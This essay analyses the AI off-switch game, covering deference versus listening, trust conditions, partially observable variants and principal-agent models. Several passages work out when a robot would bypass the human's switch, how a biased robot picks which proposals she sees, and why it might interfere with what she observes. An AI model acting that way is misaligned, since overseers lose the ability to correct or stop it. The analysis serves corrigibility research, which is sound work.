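If Alice is a good enough judge of hotels, Rob has a reason to ask her, but it is less clear why he should accept her answer. Good's theorem applies to someone who receives a signal and then chooses freely from the same options as before. A working off switch removes one of those options, because once Alice refuses, Rob can't book the hotel even if he thinks she pressed the wrong button. Neth concludes that valuing information and deferring are less closely connected than the off-switch paper suggests, since deferring gives Rob information but also leaves him with fewer choices.

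### The value of listening

Suppose the game had a fourth move, listening, in which the robot hears the verdict and then decides for itself whether to act or switch itself off. The two ways of asking have these values:

Deferring: Pr(approve) · E[U | approve]

Listening: Pr(approve) · max{E[U | approve], 0} + Pr(refuse) · max{E[U | refuse], 0}

After each verdict, a listening robot takes the better of its two options, while a deferring robot must take the one the human picked. Deferring is therefore never worth more than listening. The two are worth the same exactly when E[U | approve] ≥ 0 and E[U | refuse] ≤ 0, because a listening robot would then lose nothing by following either verdict.

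Listening to the human and being bound by the human differ in Neth's example, where Alice is unreliable. Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, and booking it without asking is worth 40.

| Alice's error rate | Deferring | Listening | Value of booking after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.5 | 40.5 | −5 |
| 1% | 40.09 | 40.09 | −0.8 |
| 2% | 39.68 | 40 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 36.4 | 40 | 20 |

At an error rate of 2%, Rob would book the hotel even if Alice refused. After her refusal, he would think it 84% likely that she dislikes the hotel. But a good booking gains her 45 on average and a bad one loses her only 5, so the 16% chance that she likes it justifies booking. Listening to her then makes no difference, while deferring to her lowers her expected payoff by 0.32.

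If the human is rational, listening to her and being bound by her lead to the same outcome, because she refuses only actions that the robot would drop anyway once it learned of her refusal. The difference therefore doesn't appear in Theorem 1. A robot facing such a human would be indifferent between deferring and listening if the rules allowed both, so the strict preference in Theorem 1 exists partly because the robot can learn the human's verdict only by agreeing to be bound by it.

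### The cost of being bound

The deference incentive can now be split into two parts:

Δ = (listening − best choice alone) − (listening − deferring)

The first bracket is the value of information, which is never negative by Good's theorem. The second is the loss from being bound, which is also never negative, but the theorem doesn't limit its size. If Alice were always wrong, listening to her and doing the opposite would be worth 40.5, while deferring to her would be worth −0.5.

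In the table, only one of the two brackets is positive at a time. Rob would book if he decided alone, so deferring changes the outcome only when Alice refuses, and Δ equals −Pr(refuse) · E[U | refuse]. This is positive exactly when he would obey a refusal voluntarily. If he is free to bypass her, the switch never stops him from making a booking he still wants to make, because in those cases he would not have deferred.

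That changes if Rob learns something more when Alice answers. Suppose she is in a hurry half the time, and Rob can tell only from the way she replies. She is always right when she has time to think and wrong 4% of the time when she is in a hurry. If Rob is free to choose, he follows her careful answers and ignores her hurried ones, which gives an average value of 40.25, so the value of her answer is 0.25. Being bound by her answer lowers the average by 0.57, so Δ is −0.32, and Rob would bypass her even though he would like to know what she thinks.

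If her hurried answers are wrong only 2% of the time, listening is still worth 0.25, but the loss from being bound falls to 0.16, so Δ is 0.09. Rob would now rather defer than book at once. But when she gives a hurried refusal, he would still book if the switch did not stop him.

The autonomy advantage that Milli and colleagues measured is this same loss from being bound, over a long series of orders. Their best possible robot learns from those orders, so it eventually disobeys some orders from any fallible human. In the one-round game, by contrast, Rob would follow an Alice who errs 1% of the time.

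### When a robot would rather be bound

The inequality between listening and deferring assumes that the robot will make good use of what it hears. A robot that doubts this may prefer to be bound by the human's decision. In the first hotel example, where U lies between −40 and 60, suppose Rob thinks there is a 10% chance that he will take Alice's answer to mean its opposite. Listening is then worth 90% × 18 − 10% × 8 = 15.4. If a system carries out her verdict automatically, deferring is still worth 18 despite his confusion.

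Neth makes a related distinction in a footnote. If the verdict takes effect automatically, a robot might refuse to defer because the human could send a misleading signal. If the robot hears the verdict and then chooses, misleading signals give it no reason to refuse, but it might still refuse because it would rather not have the information. This second robot could also defer in name only, since it can hear the verdict and ignore it. In the original game, the two versions give the same result.

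The distinction limits Neth's objection that robots sensitive to risk or ambiguity may avoid information. When a rational human's verdict takes effect automatically, deferring yields U if U is positive and 0 if it is negative. Whatever U is, this is at least as good as acting or switching off. To reach this conclusion, a robot only has to accept that an option is at least as good as another if it never turns out worse. It doesn't need exact probabilities, and it doesn't have to maximise expected utility or update its beliefs correctly. The first half of Theorem 1 therefore holds for some robots that Good's theorem does not cover.

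This counts slightly against the information reading, which traces the result to Good's theorem, but it doesn't help the agency reading, because the principle involved is even simpler and concerns a single decision maker. It applies only if Alice never makes a mistake. If she refuses a good hotel even once in a thousand times, deferring sometimes turns out worse than booking, and the robot has to weigh probabilities again.

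### The trust condition

A robot that values the human's information will defer to her only if it expects her choice to be at least as good as the one it would make itself after hearing hers. In the one-round game, this means that E[U | approve] is at least zero and E[U | refuse] is at most zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarize their result with a version of this condition, "the assumption that actor is effective at choosing actions" that fit the actor's preferences. Wängberg and colleagues likewise make deference depend on how confident the robot is in its own decision and in the human's.

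*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines a case in which the condition is sure to hold. Each player sees only part of the situation, and a robot whose observations are just garbled copies of the human's can always defer, because it knows nothing that she doesn't and so has no grounds for overruling her.

Philosophers have studied the same condition as a question about experts. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of your own, which they compare to giving someone "power of attorney". Before you learn what the expert thinks, you expect the choices that the expert's probabilities recommend to be at least as good as any option you could pick yourself.

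They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition on beliefs, which they call Total Trust. For every uncertain quantity X and every threshold t,

E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t

So if you learn only that a forecaster expects at least 10 millimetres of rain, you should expect at least 10 millimetres too. Likewise, if you learn only that the forecaster expects at most 10 millimetres, you should expect at most 10. An older principle, Reflection, requires you to adopt the expert's exact opinions once you learn them. Dorst and colleagues reject it because it rules out deferring to experts who may doubt their own expertise.

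One example shows the difference between trusting an expert to choose for you and learning from the expert's opinion. Suppose you think two possibilities, a and b, are equally likely, and you know that the expert will be 80% confident of whichever one is false. You must bet on a or b, winning 1 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. Choosing alone has an expected value of 0. Letting the expert choose is worth −1, because the expert always picks the losing bet. But if you could hear the expert's opinion before betting, you would bet the other way and win every time.

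To apply Total Trust to the off-switch game, we set X to U and t to zero. If Alice approves whenever her estimate of U is at least zero, Total Trust implies that Rob should expect U to be at least zero after she approves and at most zero after she refuses, which is the condition the game requires. At an error rate of 2%, Rob doesn't trust her in this sense, because he still values the booking at 2.8 after she refuses.

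Total Trust is a stronger condition than Rob needs to defer to Alice in the off-switch game. It covers every quantity and every threshold, while Rob has to trust Alice about only one quantity, U, at one threshold, zero. Dorst and colleagues prove that totally trusting someone about a quantity is equivalent to expecting their estimate of it to be more accurate than yours, on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Rob can defer to Alice without expecting this. If her estimate of U is always ten times too large, it is very inaccurate, but it has the right sign, so deferring to her works perfectly.

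They also discuss limited trust, such as deferring to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. They conjecture that trusting an expert on one question is equivalent to being willing to let the expert make every decision that depends on that question, but they have proved only that this willingness implies trust. The conjecture is not needed for the one-round game, which contains a single decision.

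Trust in this sense doesn't remove the advantage of listening. In another of their examples, the expert will be 90% sure of a if a is true and 80% sure of b if b is true, and you again think a and b equally likely. You should trust this expert. But suppose a bet gains 1 if a is true and loses 20 if it is not. The expert always declines it, because even a 10% chance of losing 20 outweighs a 90% chance of gaining 1. If you heard the expert's probabilities, you could work out whether a was true and take the bet only then, which would be worth 0.5 on average. As with Alice's hurried answers, learning more than someone's decision can give you a reason to overrule a person you would otherwise have trusted.

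*Deference Done Better* also assumes that the expert's probabilities are used to serve the utilities of the person deferring, as they are when Rob and Alice have common payoffs. If their interests differ, Rob could trust Alice's knowledge and still object to how she would use it.

### Who needs the verdict to be binding

A robot that trusts its own reasoning never expects to gain from being bound, so only someone who trusts that reasoning less has a reason to bind it. The overconfident robot from earlier has a bad prior that leaves Alice 6.7 units worse off per booking. Letting it listen to her and then choose would not help, because it would ignore her refusals. A switch it could not ignore or bypass would recover the whole loss, although the robot would wrongly expect to lose by it.

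Carey reaches a similar conclusion by comparing a robot that may ignore shutdown orders with one that must obey them. He also considers rewarding a faulty robot for accepting shutdown, and finds problems with both rewards he examines. A large reward makes every robot shut down, including the 90% that have no fault, so the human gains nothing. A reward equal to what the robot expects from carrying on makes it roughly indifferent, so it will avoid the switch for a trivial benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts.

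Other proposals for making a robot accept shutdown don't rely on the human knowing anything. Wängberg and colleagues list agents that are indifferent to shutdown, can't learn that it is possible, or prefer to be switched off. In principle, such an agent would accept shutdown by lightning as readily as shutdown by the human.

The information reading therefore explains why the robot wants the human's verdict, but not why the verdict should be final. That depends on who holds authority, which matters most when the robot has heard the human and still disagrees. An employment contract settles this for employees, and economists have models of why people agree to such contracts. The off-switch game has no such agreement. Its rules stop the robot from going ahead after a refusal. With a rational human, Δ in Theorem 1 would be the same if the rules instead let the robot hear the verdict and then choose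 for itself.

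## When human and robot each know something the other does not

Until now, Rob has known nothing about the hotel that Alice didn't also know. That fits a robot that is unsure only about her tastes, but software often has information that its user lacks. A program that has read a whole codebase may know exactly what its proposed change will do but not whether the user wants it.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Andrew Garber and colleagues, AAAI 2025) gives both players private information. The state of the world is drawn at random, and each player sees part of it or a clue to it. The robot then has its three usual moves. If it defers, the human approves or refuses based on what she has seen. The players still share the same payoff, deferring itself carries no penalty, and the game lasts one round.

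The human is still rational, but now in the broader sense that she makes the best choice she can with the information she has. She may not know U, so she can't always approve exactly the actions with U ≥ 0.

### The File Deletion Game

A woman wants a software assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant's code for the job is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. It can run the code, ask her whether to run it, or drop it for a payoff of 0.

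| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code merely fails on the newer one.

Suppose the assistant always asks. The woman doesn't know which code she is approving, so she decides by the average payoff in her row. That average is −1 on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so she refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0. The code runs only in the two cells of the bottom row, for an expected payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

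The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The human gives the same answers as before, so legacy code runs on both versions and modern code runs only on 2.0. The payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well. If they could pool what they know, they would get (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

The deference incentive, Δ, explains the difference. When the assistant has legacy code, running it is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. If the assistant asks, she refuses on version 1.0, where the code would have worked, and approves on version 2.0, where it fails. Asking is worth (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5, so Δ is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5. When the assistant has modern code, running it is worth 0 on average and asking is worth 2.5, so Δ is 2.5.

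In both cases the assistant is unsure whether the code will help or harm. If the woman knew U, the assistant would strictly prefer to ask each time, by Theorem 1. But she knows only half of what determines U, and her refusals are a good guide only for modern code. When she refuses legacy code, the assistant still expects a gain of 3 from running it. The trust condition from the previous section therefore fails, even though she uses her information correctly.

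### What the human learns from being asked

If a woman knows that the assistant's strategy is to ask only about modern code, she can infer from being asked that the code is modern. For this reason, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* describes deference as a form of implicit communication. In the File Deletion Game, this inference makes her more certain but doesn't change her answers, because she would have refused on 1.0 and approved on 2.0 without it.

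The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* has an example in which the hint does change the human's answer. Two coins can illustrate it, one visible only to the human and the other only to the robot. An action gains 2 if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match. The action is worth 0.5 to her on average whatever her coin shows, so without a hint she always approves.

Now suppose the robot acts at once if its coin shows heads and asks the human if it shows tails. When the robot asks, she knows that its coin shows tails, so she approves if her own coin shows heads and refuses if her own shows tails. The average payoff is 3/4, the best the pair can do. If the robot asked every time, she would learn nothing from the question and the payoff would be 1/2. The robot acts without asking her half the time partly because this makes its questions informative.

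### Whoever knows more can decide

In some games of this kind, one player can safely make every decision. A player's observations are redundant if they are no more than a garbled copy of the other player's. Proposition 4.3 of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* has two halves:

1. If the robot's observations are redundant, some best plan has the robot always ask.
2. If the human's observations are redundant, some best plan has the robot never ask.

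The first half holds when the robot sees exactly what the human sees, because the human can reproduce the result of any best plan for the pair by approving the action when the plan would take it and refusing otherwise. The robot can therefore always ask without lowering the payoff. Giving the robot less information can't raise the best possible payoff, and always asking still achieves it because that plan doesn't use what the robot sees. The second half holds for the same reason, except that the robot acts or switches itself off where the human would have approved or refused.

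The original off-switch game is the case where the human knows everything the robot knows. The proposition doesn't require her to know everything about the world.

Communication can put either player in the stronger position, and in the File Deletion Game one word is enough. If the assistant can tell the woman whether the code is legacy or modern, she knows everything relevant, so the assistant can always ask her. If she can instead tell the assistant which version she is running, it knows everything relevant and never needs to ask. The payoff is 2 in both cases.

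### Better information never lowers the best payoff

Good's theorem concerns one person, but *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives an analogue for the pair. Its Theorem 4.7 states that better information for either player, or for both, never lowers the payoff from the pair's best plan. The theorem applies work by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), whose *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* compared the signals that players with a shared goal might receive before they act.

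"Better" here refers to an extension of Blackwell's ordering to two players. One pair of signals is better than another if the players could turn the first into the second by adding noise. Each player must add noise to their own signal without seeing the other's, but both may use the same coin toss to decide how. As in Blackwell's theorem, better-informed players can then imitate worse-informed ones, and the converse holds too.

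The game with the two coins shows why each player has to add the noise separately. Suppose that the human no longer sees her coin and learns only whether the two coins differ, while the robot sees nothing. This signal contains less information than the two coins together, since anyone who saw both could work it out. Yet the payoff rises from 3/4 to 1, because the human now knows the one fact that matters. Before, that fact was split between the two players, so neither could use it. A single decision maker can't gain from having less information in this way, because they already have all of the pair's information themselves.

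### Better information can reduce deference

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that telling the human more does not always make the robot defer more, even though the robot can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows. The counterexample is a variant of the File Deletion Game with three versions of the operating system and two new types of code. All six combinations are equally likely.

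| Value of running the code | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first the woman sees only the first digit of her version number. If it is 1, running the code loses 3/4 on average, so she refuses. If it is 2, she approves. The assistant's best strategy is to ask about both types of code, for a payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. (An appendix to the full version puts this at 2/3, but the table implies 1.)

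If she can now see the whole version number, she still refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0, but she also approves on 1.1, because the code is worth 0.5 there on average. The assistant's best response is to run code A immediately and ask only about code B. The payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3, and the assistant asks half as often.

The assistant stops asking the human about code A because her new information has made her a worse judge of it. She approves on version 1.1 because code B works there, and she refuses on version 1.0 because code B would crash the computer. Both answers are wrong for code A, which works on 1.0 and fails on 1.1. If the assistant had to keep asking about everything, the payoff would be 7/6, which is better than before she had the extra information but worse than 4/3.

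Keeping the robot ignorant can backfire too. In another example, a robot offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code but sometimes introduces new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs.

| Value of the robot's repairs | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
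| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

A robot that can tell few, some and many bugs apart goes ahead when there are many and asks otherwise. When asked, novices approve and experts refuse, so the robot makes only the repairs that help, for an expected payoff of 11/6. If the robot can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few bugs. Otherwise it goes ahead, because asking would prevent a loss of 1 when an expert has some bugs but give up a gain of 2 when an expert has many. A designer who limited the robot's information to make it more deferential would therefore make it ask less often, in a third of cases instead of two thirds, and lower the payoff to 5/3.

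These reversals all occur because new information lets the pair separate cases they previously had to treat alike, and so choose better when to act. For example, in the three-version game they can now run the code everywhere except where it loses 5. The robot may need to ask more or less often, depending on which player can tell the relevant cases apart.

Limited communication has equally irregular effects. The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* describes a robot that may face either of two rare situations or a common one. If it can't send the human anything, it always asks. If it can send one of two messages, it uses them to tell her which rare situation it faces, and it acts alone in the common one. With a third message it can tell her everything, so it can go back to always asking. (With the printed payoffs, always asking does equally well in the two-message case,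 but a slightly higher payoff in one cell would break the tie.) In a second example, letting the human send the robot one of two messages raises the share of cases in which the robot asks from 20% to 40%, and the payoff from 1 to 1.3.

In all these games the robot bypasses the human only when that raises her expected payoff. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* argues that the payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about, in which case designers might accept a lower payoff in return for more deference. If the robot always asks, her expected payoff falls by 3/4 of a point in the File Deletion Game, and by 1/6 of a point in the three-version game when she sees the whole version number. It is an open question how often real systems face situations like these.

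*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* calls this the most general variant of the off-switch game. The paper proves its own guarantee in an adapted version that also tests whether the robot would actually shut down if it waited and the human then refused.

### When the human ignores what the question reveals

Theorem 4.7 assumes that the players find and follow their best joint plan, which is often unrealistic. Even deciding whether some plan reaches a given payoff is computationally hard (NP-complete). In experiments, people who can't coordinate in advance tend to reason only a step or two ahead about each other's thinking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* therefore also considers a human who acts only on her own observations and ignores that the robot asked.

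Giving this human more information can lower the payoff. Suppose three situations are equally likely. In the first, an action gains 1. In the second, it gains 2 if a fact that only the robot can see is favourable, and loses 3 if that fact is unfavourable. In the third, it loses 4. The fact is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, whatever the situation.

If the human can recognise only the third situation, she refuses there and approves in the other two, where the action is worth 1/4 on average. The robot asks when the fact is favourable and switches itself off otherwise, for a payoff of 1/2. If she can tell all three situations apart, she also refuses in the second, where the action loses 0.5 on average. The robot can then do no better than to always ask, and the payoff falls to 1/3. If she had realised that the robot would ask only when the fact was favourable, she would have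 approved in the second situation and the payoff would have stayed at 1/2.

So a robot that wants only what is good for the human would prefer her to see less, and might have reason to interfere with what she sees. Extra information for the robot, however, never lowers the payoff. Her answers don't depend on the robot's strategy, so it faces an ordinary single-person decision, to which Blackwell's result applies.

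*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives a more dramatic example. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a top shelf at high speed when its sensors detect that a bracket is giving way. The grab would topple the stack, a loss of 840 for the operator. She can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. She values a safe grab at 430, so her expected gain from the grab is 49.

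Asking her reduces the payoff by 100. If she would infer nothing from being asked, she would let the grab go ahead, so the robot doesn't ask and topples the stack. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, it asks and she stops it. Tong's robot is only 50% sure that she would mind the damage, but this shared understanding is still worth 30% × (50% × 840 − 100) = 96 on average. The accident also depends on the rule in Tong's game that the robot cannot switch itself off.

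If the game is repeated, the operator can learn from the toppled stacks. The robot can also ask even when it expects her to approve. It loses 100 by asking and the stack still falls, but in the next round she knows that its questions mean danger. The robot may therefore have a reason to ask someone whose immediate answer will be wrong, which it never has in the one-round game.

### The economic theory of teams

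Economists call a group like this a team. Its members share one goal but know different things and control different actions. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams from the 1950s and set it out in a 1972 book. Pratt and Zeckhauser write that team members have "an automatic incentive to co-operate" and are limited only by what they can tell each other.

Other work in economics does not assume a shared goal, since employees may, as Groves points out, pursue their own aims. Thomas Marschak's survey of organisations, *Organization Structure* (2006), first covers members who reliably follow the rules, whom he compares to "well-programmed robots", and then self-interested members who need an inducement. One of his examples is a firm in which each manager knows the cost of making one product, but each product's price depends on how much the firm makes of every product. Even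 if every manager cares only about total profit, the firm has to decide who tells what to whom and who chooses the quantities.

The off-switch game with two-sided information is a team problem, like that of the loyal managers, and its information is nonclassical. Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues call a team's information nonclassical if one member's action can affect what a second member knows while the second lacks some of the first's information. In the File Deletion Game, the woman learns something about the code from the assistant's question, but she can't see the code herself. The original off-switch game isn't nonclassical, because the human already knows everything the robot knows.

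Researchers who study organisations have also faced the problem of predicting who will decide as information improves. Thomas Marschak quotes two opposite conjectures about how cheaper information technology would affect firms. One, from 1958, was that decisions would move to the top. The other, more recent, is that firms would give lower-level managers wider authority.

In the off-switch game, then, the value-of-information principle determines how much the human and robot can achieve together. It doesn't by itself determine who should decide, which depends on how knowledge is distributed between them. In the File Deletion Game, for example, a woman whose assistant always asks and one whose assistant never asks can both get a payoff of 2.

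The information reading therefore needs an addition from team theory when the robot has knowledge of its own, but this addition involves no conflict of interest. The assistant that runs legacy code without asking aims only at the woman's payoff, and she would choose the same strategy for it herself. This is not an agency problem, even though principal-agent models commonly include an employee who knows things the employer doesn't.

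## Adding a conflict of interest: what principal-agent models explain

Private information creates an agency problem only when the agent who has it also wants something different from the principal. Harris and Raviv (1979) build their theory of contracts on this combination of diverging incentives and unequal information. Economists call the problem hidden action when the principal can't observe what the agent does, and hidden information when the agent knows something the principal doesn't, such as how long a job should take. In both cases, the principal responds in advance with a contract or a rule about who decides.

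The original off-switch game has only one of these features, private information. The human holds that information, and the agency reading treats the human as the principal. The human sees what the robot does, the two share the same payoff, and neither chooses the rules. Adding the missing features to the hotel example shows what each would contribute.

### A robot that earns a commission

Suppose Rob still cares about Alice's utility but also gains b whenever a booking goes through, perhaps because the hotel pays a commission. This b is his bias. Alice is rational and judges the booking only by what it is worth to her. (The calculation is an original illustration and does not come from the published work on the game.)

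Booking at once is now worth 10 + b to Rob. If he defers, Alice approves 60% of the time, so he expects 18 + 0.6b. Deferring therefore beats acting by

(18 + 0.6b) − (10 + b) = 8 − 0.4b

The 8 is the value of Alice's information, as in the original example. The 0.4b is the commission Rob expects to lose by deferring, because she refuses 40% of the time. The conflict of interest therefore weakens the incentive to defer that her information gives him.

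| Bias b | Acting at once | Deferring | Advantage of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| 20 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 30 | 40 | 36 | −4 |
| 40 | 50 | 42 | −8 |

Rob defers until his bias, b, reaches 20, the average loss to Alice from the bookings she refuses. The two numbers match because deferring changes the outcome only when she refuses. A refusal spares Rob an average loss of 20, which he would bear through his concern for her, but costs him the commission, b. His expected gain from deferring is therefore 8 − 0.4b, or 0.4 × (20 − b). Once his bias passes 20, he bypasses her and her expected utility drops from 18 to 10.

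So a robot can defer without common payoffs, provided its own stake is small compared with the harm the human would prevent. A confident robot stops deferring at a smaller bias. If the booking is worth between −10 and 90, the advantage of deferring is 0.1 × (5 − b), so Rob stops deferring when his bias b exceeds 5.

The conflict can also run the other way, as with the textbook employee who would rather not work. This corresponds to a negative b. If the effort of booking lowers Rob's payoff by 10, both booking at once and switching himself off are worth 0 to him, while deferring is worth 12. His incentive to defer is greater than it was without the conflict, because he no longer wants to book unless Alice confirms that the trip is worthwhile. He switches himself off without asking only if the effort lowers his payoff by more than 30.

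### Contracts that restore deference

At b = 30, Rob prefers bypassing by 4 units. A penalty of 4 for bypassing makes him indifferent, and any larger penalty makes him defer. This penalty is a simple contract. To use it, Alice needs to know how large Rob's bias is and whether he bypassed her, but nothing about the hotel.

She could also pay Rob a bonus of just over 4 for each proposal. The bonus has the same effect on him, but she has to pay it every time, whereas an effective penalty costs her nothing because he never incurs it. His deference is worth 8 to her, so the bonus is worth paying only while his bias is below 40.

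Another remedy is to tie Rob's reward to results. If he receives an extra half unit for every unit of utility that Alice gains, and loses half a unit for every unit she loses, booking and deferring are both worth 45 to him. Any larger share makes him defer. This is closer to the contracts in the economics of hidden action, but it requires a measure of Alice's utility, which she couldn't write down. A penalty for bypassing doesn't require that measure.

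The penalty requires somebody to notice when Rob bypasses Alice. If she catches him only a quarter of the time, the penalty has to be four times as large, or 16. Employers also have imperfect information about what people did, and Holmstrom (1979) gives the supervision of employees and managerial accounting as examples of how they use it. He asks when such information improves on a contract that depends only on the result. For Rob, detecting a quarter of his bypasses is enough, as long as Alice can impose a penalty of 16.

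Even a perfectly enforced penalty doesn't fully protect Alice when Rob chooses which hotel to propose. Suppose one hotel is worth 50 to Alice and pays no commission, while another is worth 5 to her and pays Rob 60. He proposes the second, which is worth 65 to him, and she approves because 5 is better than nothing. Rob has deferred correctly, but Alice is 45 units worse off than if he had proposed the first hotel, as he would have with common payoffs. An off switch lets her refuse a bad proposal, but a robot with its own interests can still choose which proposals she sees.

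### Handing a decision down

In the economics of delegation, the person with authority usually knows less than the person they might delegate it to. In the late 1970s, Bengt Holmström studied this problem for an employer who can't make an employee's pay depend on the employee's decision. Instead, the employer chooses a set of permitted options and lets the employee pick one.

Suppose an employer must set a travel budget. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The employee knows the right amount but always wants to spend $10 more. The employer's loss is the square of the gap between the actual budget and the right one. The figures below follow from this standard model.

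Without any information, the employer does best to set a budget of $50, for an average loss of 833. Asking the employee helps only partly, because if the employer believed every report, an employee who needed $40 would ask for $50. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in such cases the informed side can convey only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Here there are at most two ranges, and the employer sets a budget of $15 for "below $30" and $65 for "above $30". An employee who needs exactly $30 would like $40, which is equally far from both budgets, so nobody has reason to report the wrong range. The paper also shows that reports become more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

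The remaining option is to let the employee decide.

| Employer's average loss | Bias of $10 | Bias of $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide without asking | 833 | 833 |
| Ask, then decide | 308 | 833 |
| Let the employee decide | 100 | 900 |
| Let the employee decide up to the best cap | 87 | 540 |

With full delegation and a bias of $10, the employee overspends by $10 every time, for a loss of 100. Asking for a report leads to a larger loss, because it leaves the employer guessing within ranges $30 and $70 wide. Wouter Dessein analysed this trade-off in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). Delegating uses all of the employee's information but also accepts all of the bias. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, summarise the finding that full delegation is better than asking for a report if the bias is known and not too large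 relative to the employer's uncertainty. In this example the limit is about $29, beyond which the employer would rather guess than delegate without restrictions. A spending cap makes delegation better than guessing for a wider range of biases, and Holmström proved that for this kind of problem the best set of permitted options is an interval. The best cap is $90 for a bias of $10 and $70 for a bias of $30, and delegation with a cap beats guessing until the bias reaches $50.

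People in experiments follow only part of this theory. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof had managers choose among three projects when only the worker knew which of four situations they faced. The manager's and worker's interests agreed in three situations and clashed in the fourth. In theory, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects if the chance of agreement exceeds 70%, two if it lies between about 52% and 70%, and only one below that. Managers restricted workers more when interests diverged more, but the degree of divergence had no clear effect on whether they delegated. Many kept the decision and relied on what workers told them, which worked better than predicted because workers mostly lied only when interests clashed.

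### Handing a decision up

Rob, the robot in the off-switch game, has the employer's role in these models because he can make the decision but lacks information that Alice has. Unlike the employer, he delegates the decision to the person he works for rather than to a subordinate. From Rob's point of view, Alice is the informed party whose preferences might differ from his.

The same trade-off explains the numbers in the commission example. At b = 30, Rob would like to make every booking worth more than −30 to Alice. She prevents the bookings that both would reject, which raises his payoff by 0.5 on average. But she also prevents those worth between −30 and 0 to her, which only he wants, and this lowers his payoff by 4.5. The net effect is the −4 in the table. With no bias, the loss disappears and the whole gain of 8 remains. In both settings, the decision should go to whoever has the information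 unless that person's interests are too different.

Rob could keep the decision and ask Alice how bad the hotel is. At b = 30, he would drop the booking if he learned that it was worth less than −30 to her. But she knows this, so she would describe every hotel she dislikes as terrible. Rob would then learn from her complaint only that the hotel is bad for her. The booking would still be worth 10 to him on average, so he would go ahead. Unlike human error alone, the conflict of interest gives the human a reason to exaggerate, which keeps the robot from getting information that she has and it could use.

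Economists have also studied decisions passed up to a superior, or at least across to an equal. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) considers a proposer, such as Congress, that is unsure which bills a president would veto. Sometimes the proposer does best to offer a full menu and let the other side choose. Suppose Congress wants to spend as much as possible up to 100, while the president's ideal amount is more likely to be small than large, with a probability density that falls in a straight line to zero at 100. The president signs any bill that is closer to this ideal than no spending at all. The best single bill is then for about 67 and passes 44% of the time, so average spending is about 30. If Congress lets the president pick any amount, average spending is about 33.

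This is the closest match to the robot in the delegation literature, since an uninformed proposer gives the choice to someone who knows their own preferences better. It also shows that a conflict of interest can itself lead to deference. Congress defers to the president because it fears a veto, not because it wants to please the president. Rob doesn't fear a veto because he can book without asking. If he had to ask, he would propose the hotel even if he were heavily biased, because 36 is better than nothing, and his good behaviour would reveal little about his interests.

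The off switch resembles what economists call veto delegation, where the principal can either accept the agent's proposal or fall back on an outside option. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) notes that legislatures use it when they can only approve or reject a committee's bill. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme, but Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, argues that this result does not hold in another reasonable model of the same choice. Both consider a principal who knows less than the agent. In the original off-switch game, Alice holds the veto and knows everything relevant, so Dessein's result is not an argument against giving her a switch.

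### Formal authority without control

Alice can hold the switch without controlling any decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the model, an employee looks for a project and recommends one, and the boss may investigate the options too. She picks the project she prefers if she learns enough, but if she learns nothing, she approves the recommendation because a project she picked herself could be worse. The employee then has real authority, even though the boss could overrule him. A boss with too many decisions to make ends up approving many projects that aren't the best for her.

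If Alice is overloaded and approves every booking, Rob gets the same payoff, including his commission, whether he asks or not. Even at b = 30, he has no reason to bypass her. A robot with a large bias may therefore defer every time, and nothing will look wrong until Alice starts to read its proposals. Deference is a poor test of a robot's interests unless the human sometimes refuses.

Aghion and Tirole also find a drawback of close supervision that the off-switch game leaves out. An employee searches for projects partly because he hopes to carry out the one he likes. If the boss is well informed half of the time, an employee who finds such a project gets his way only half as often, which halves his reward for searching harder. Giving him formal authority restores his initiative but reduces the boss's control. The boss's formal authority may also lead the employee to tell her less when their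 aims differ enough, because he fears how she will use what she learns, but it may encourage him to tell her more when their aims are close.

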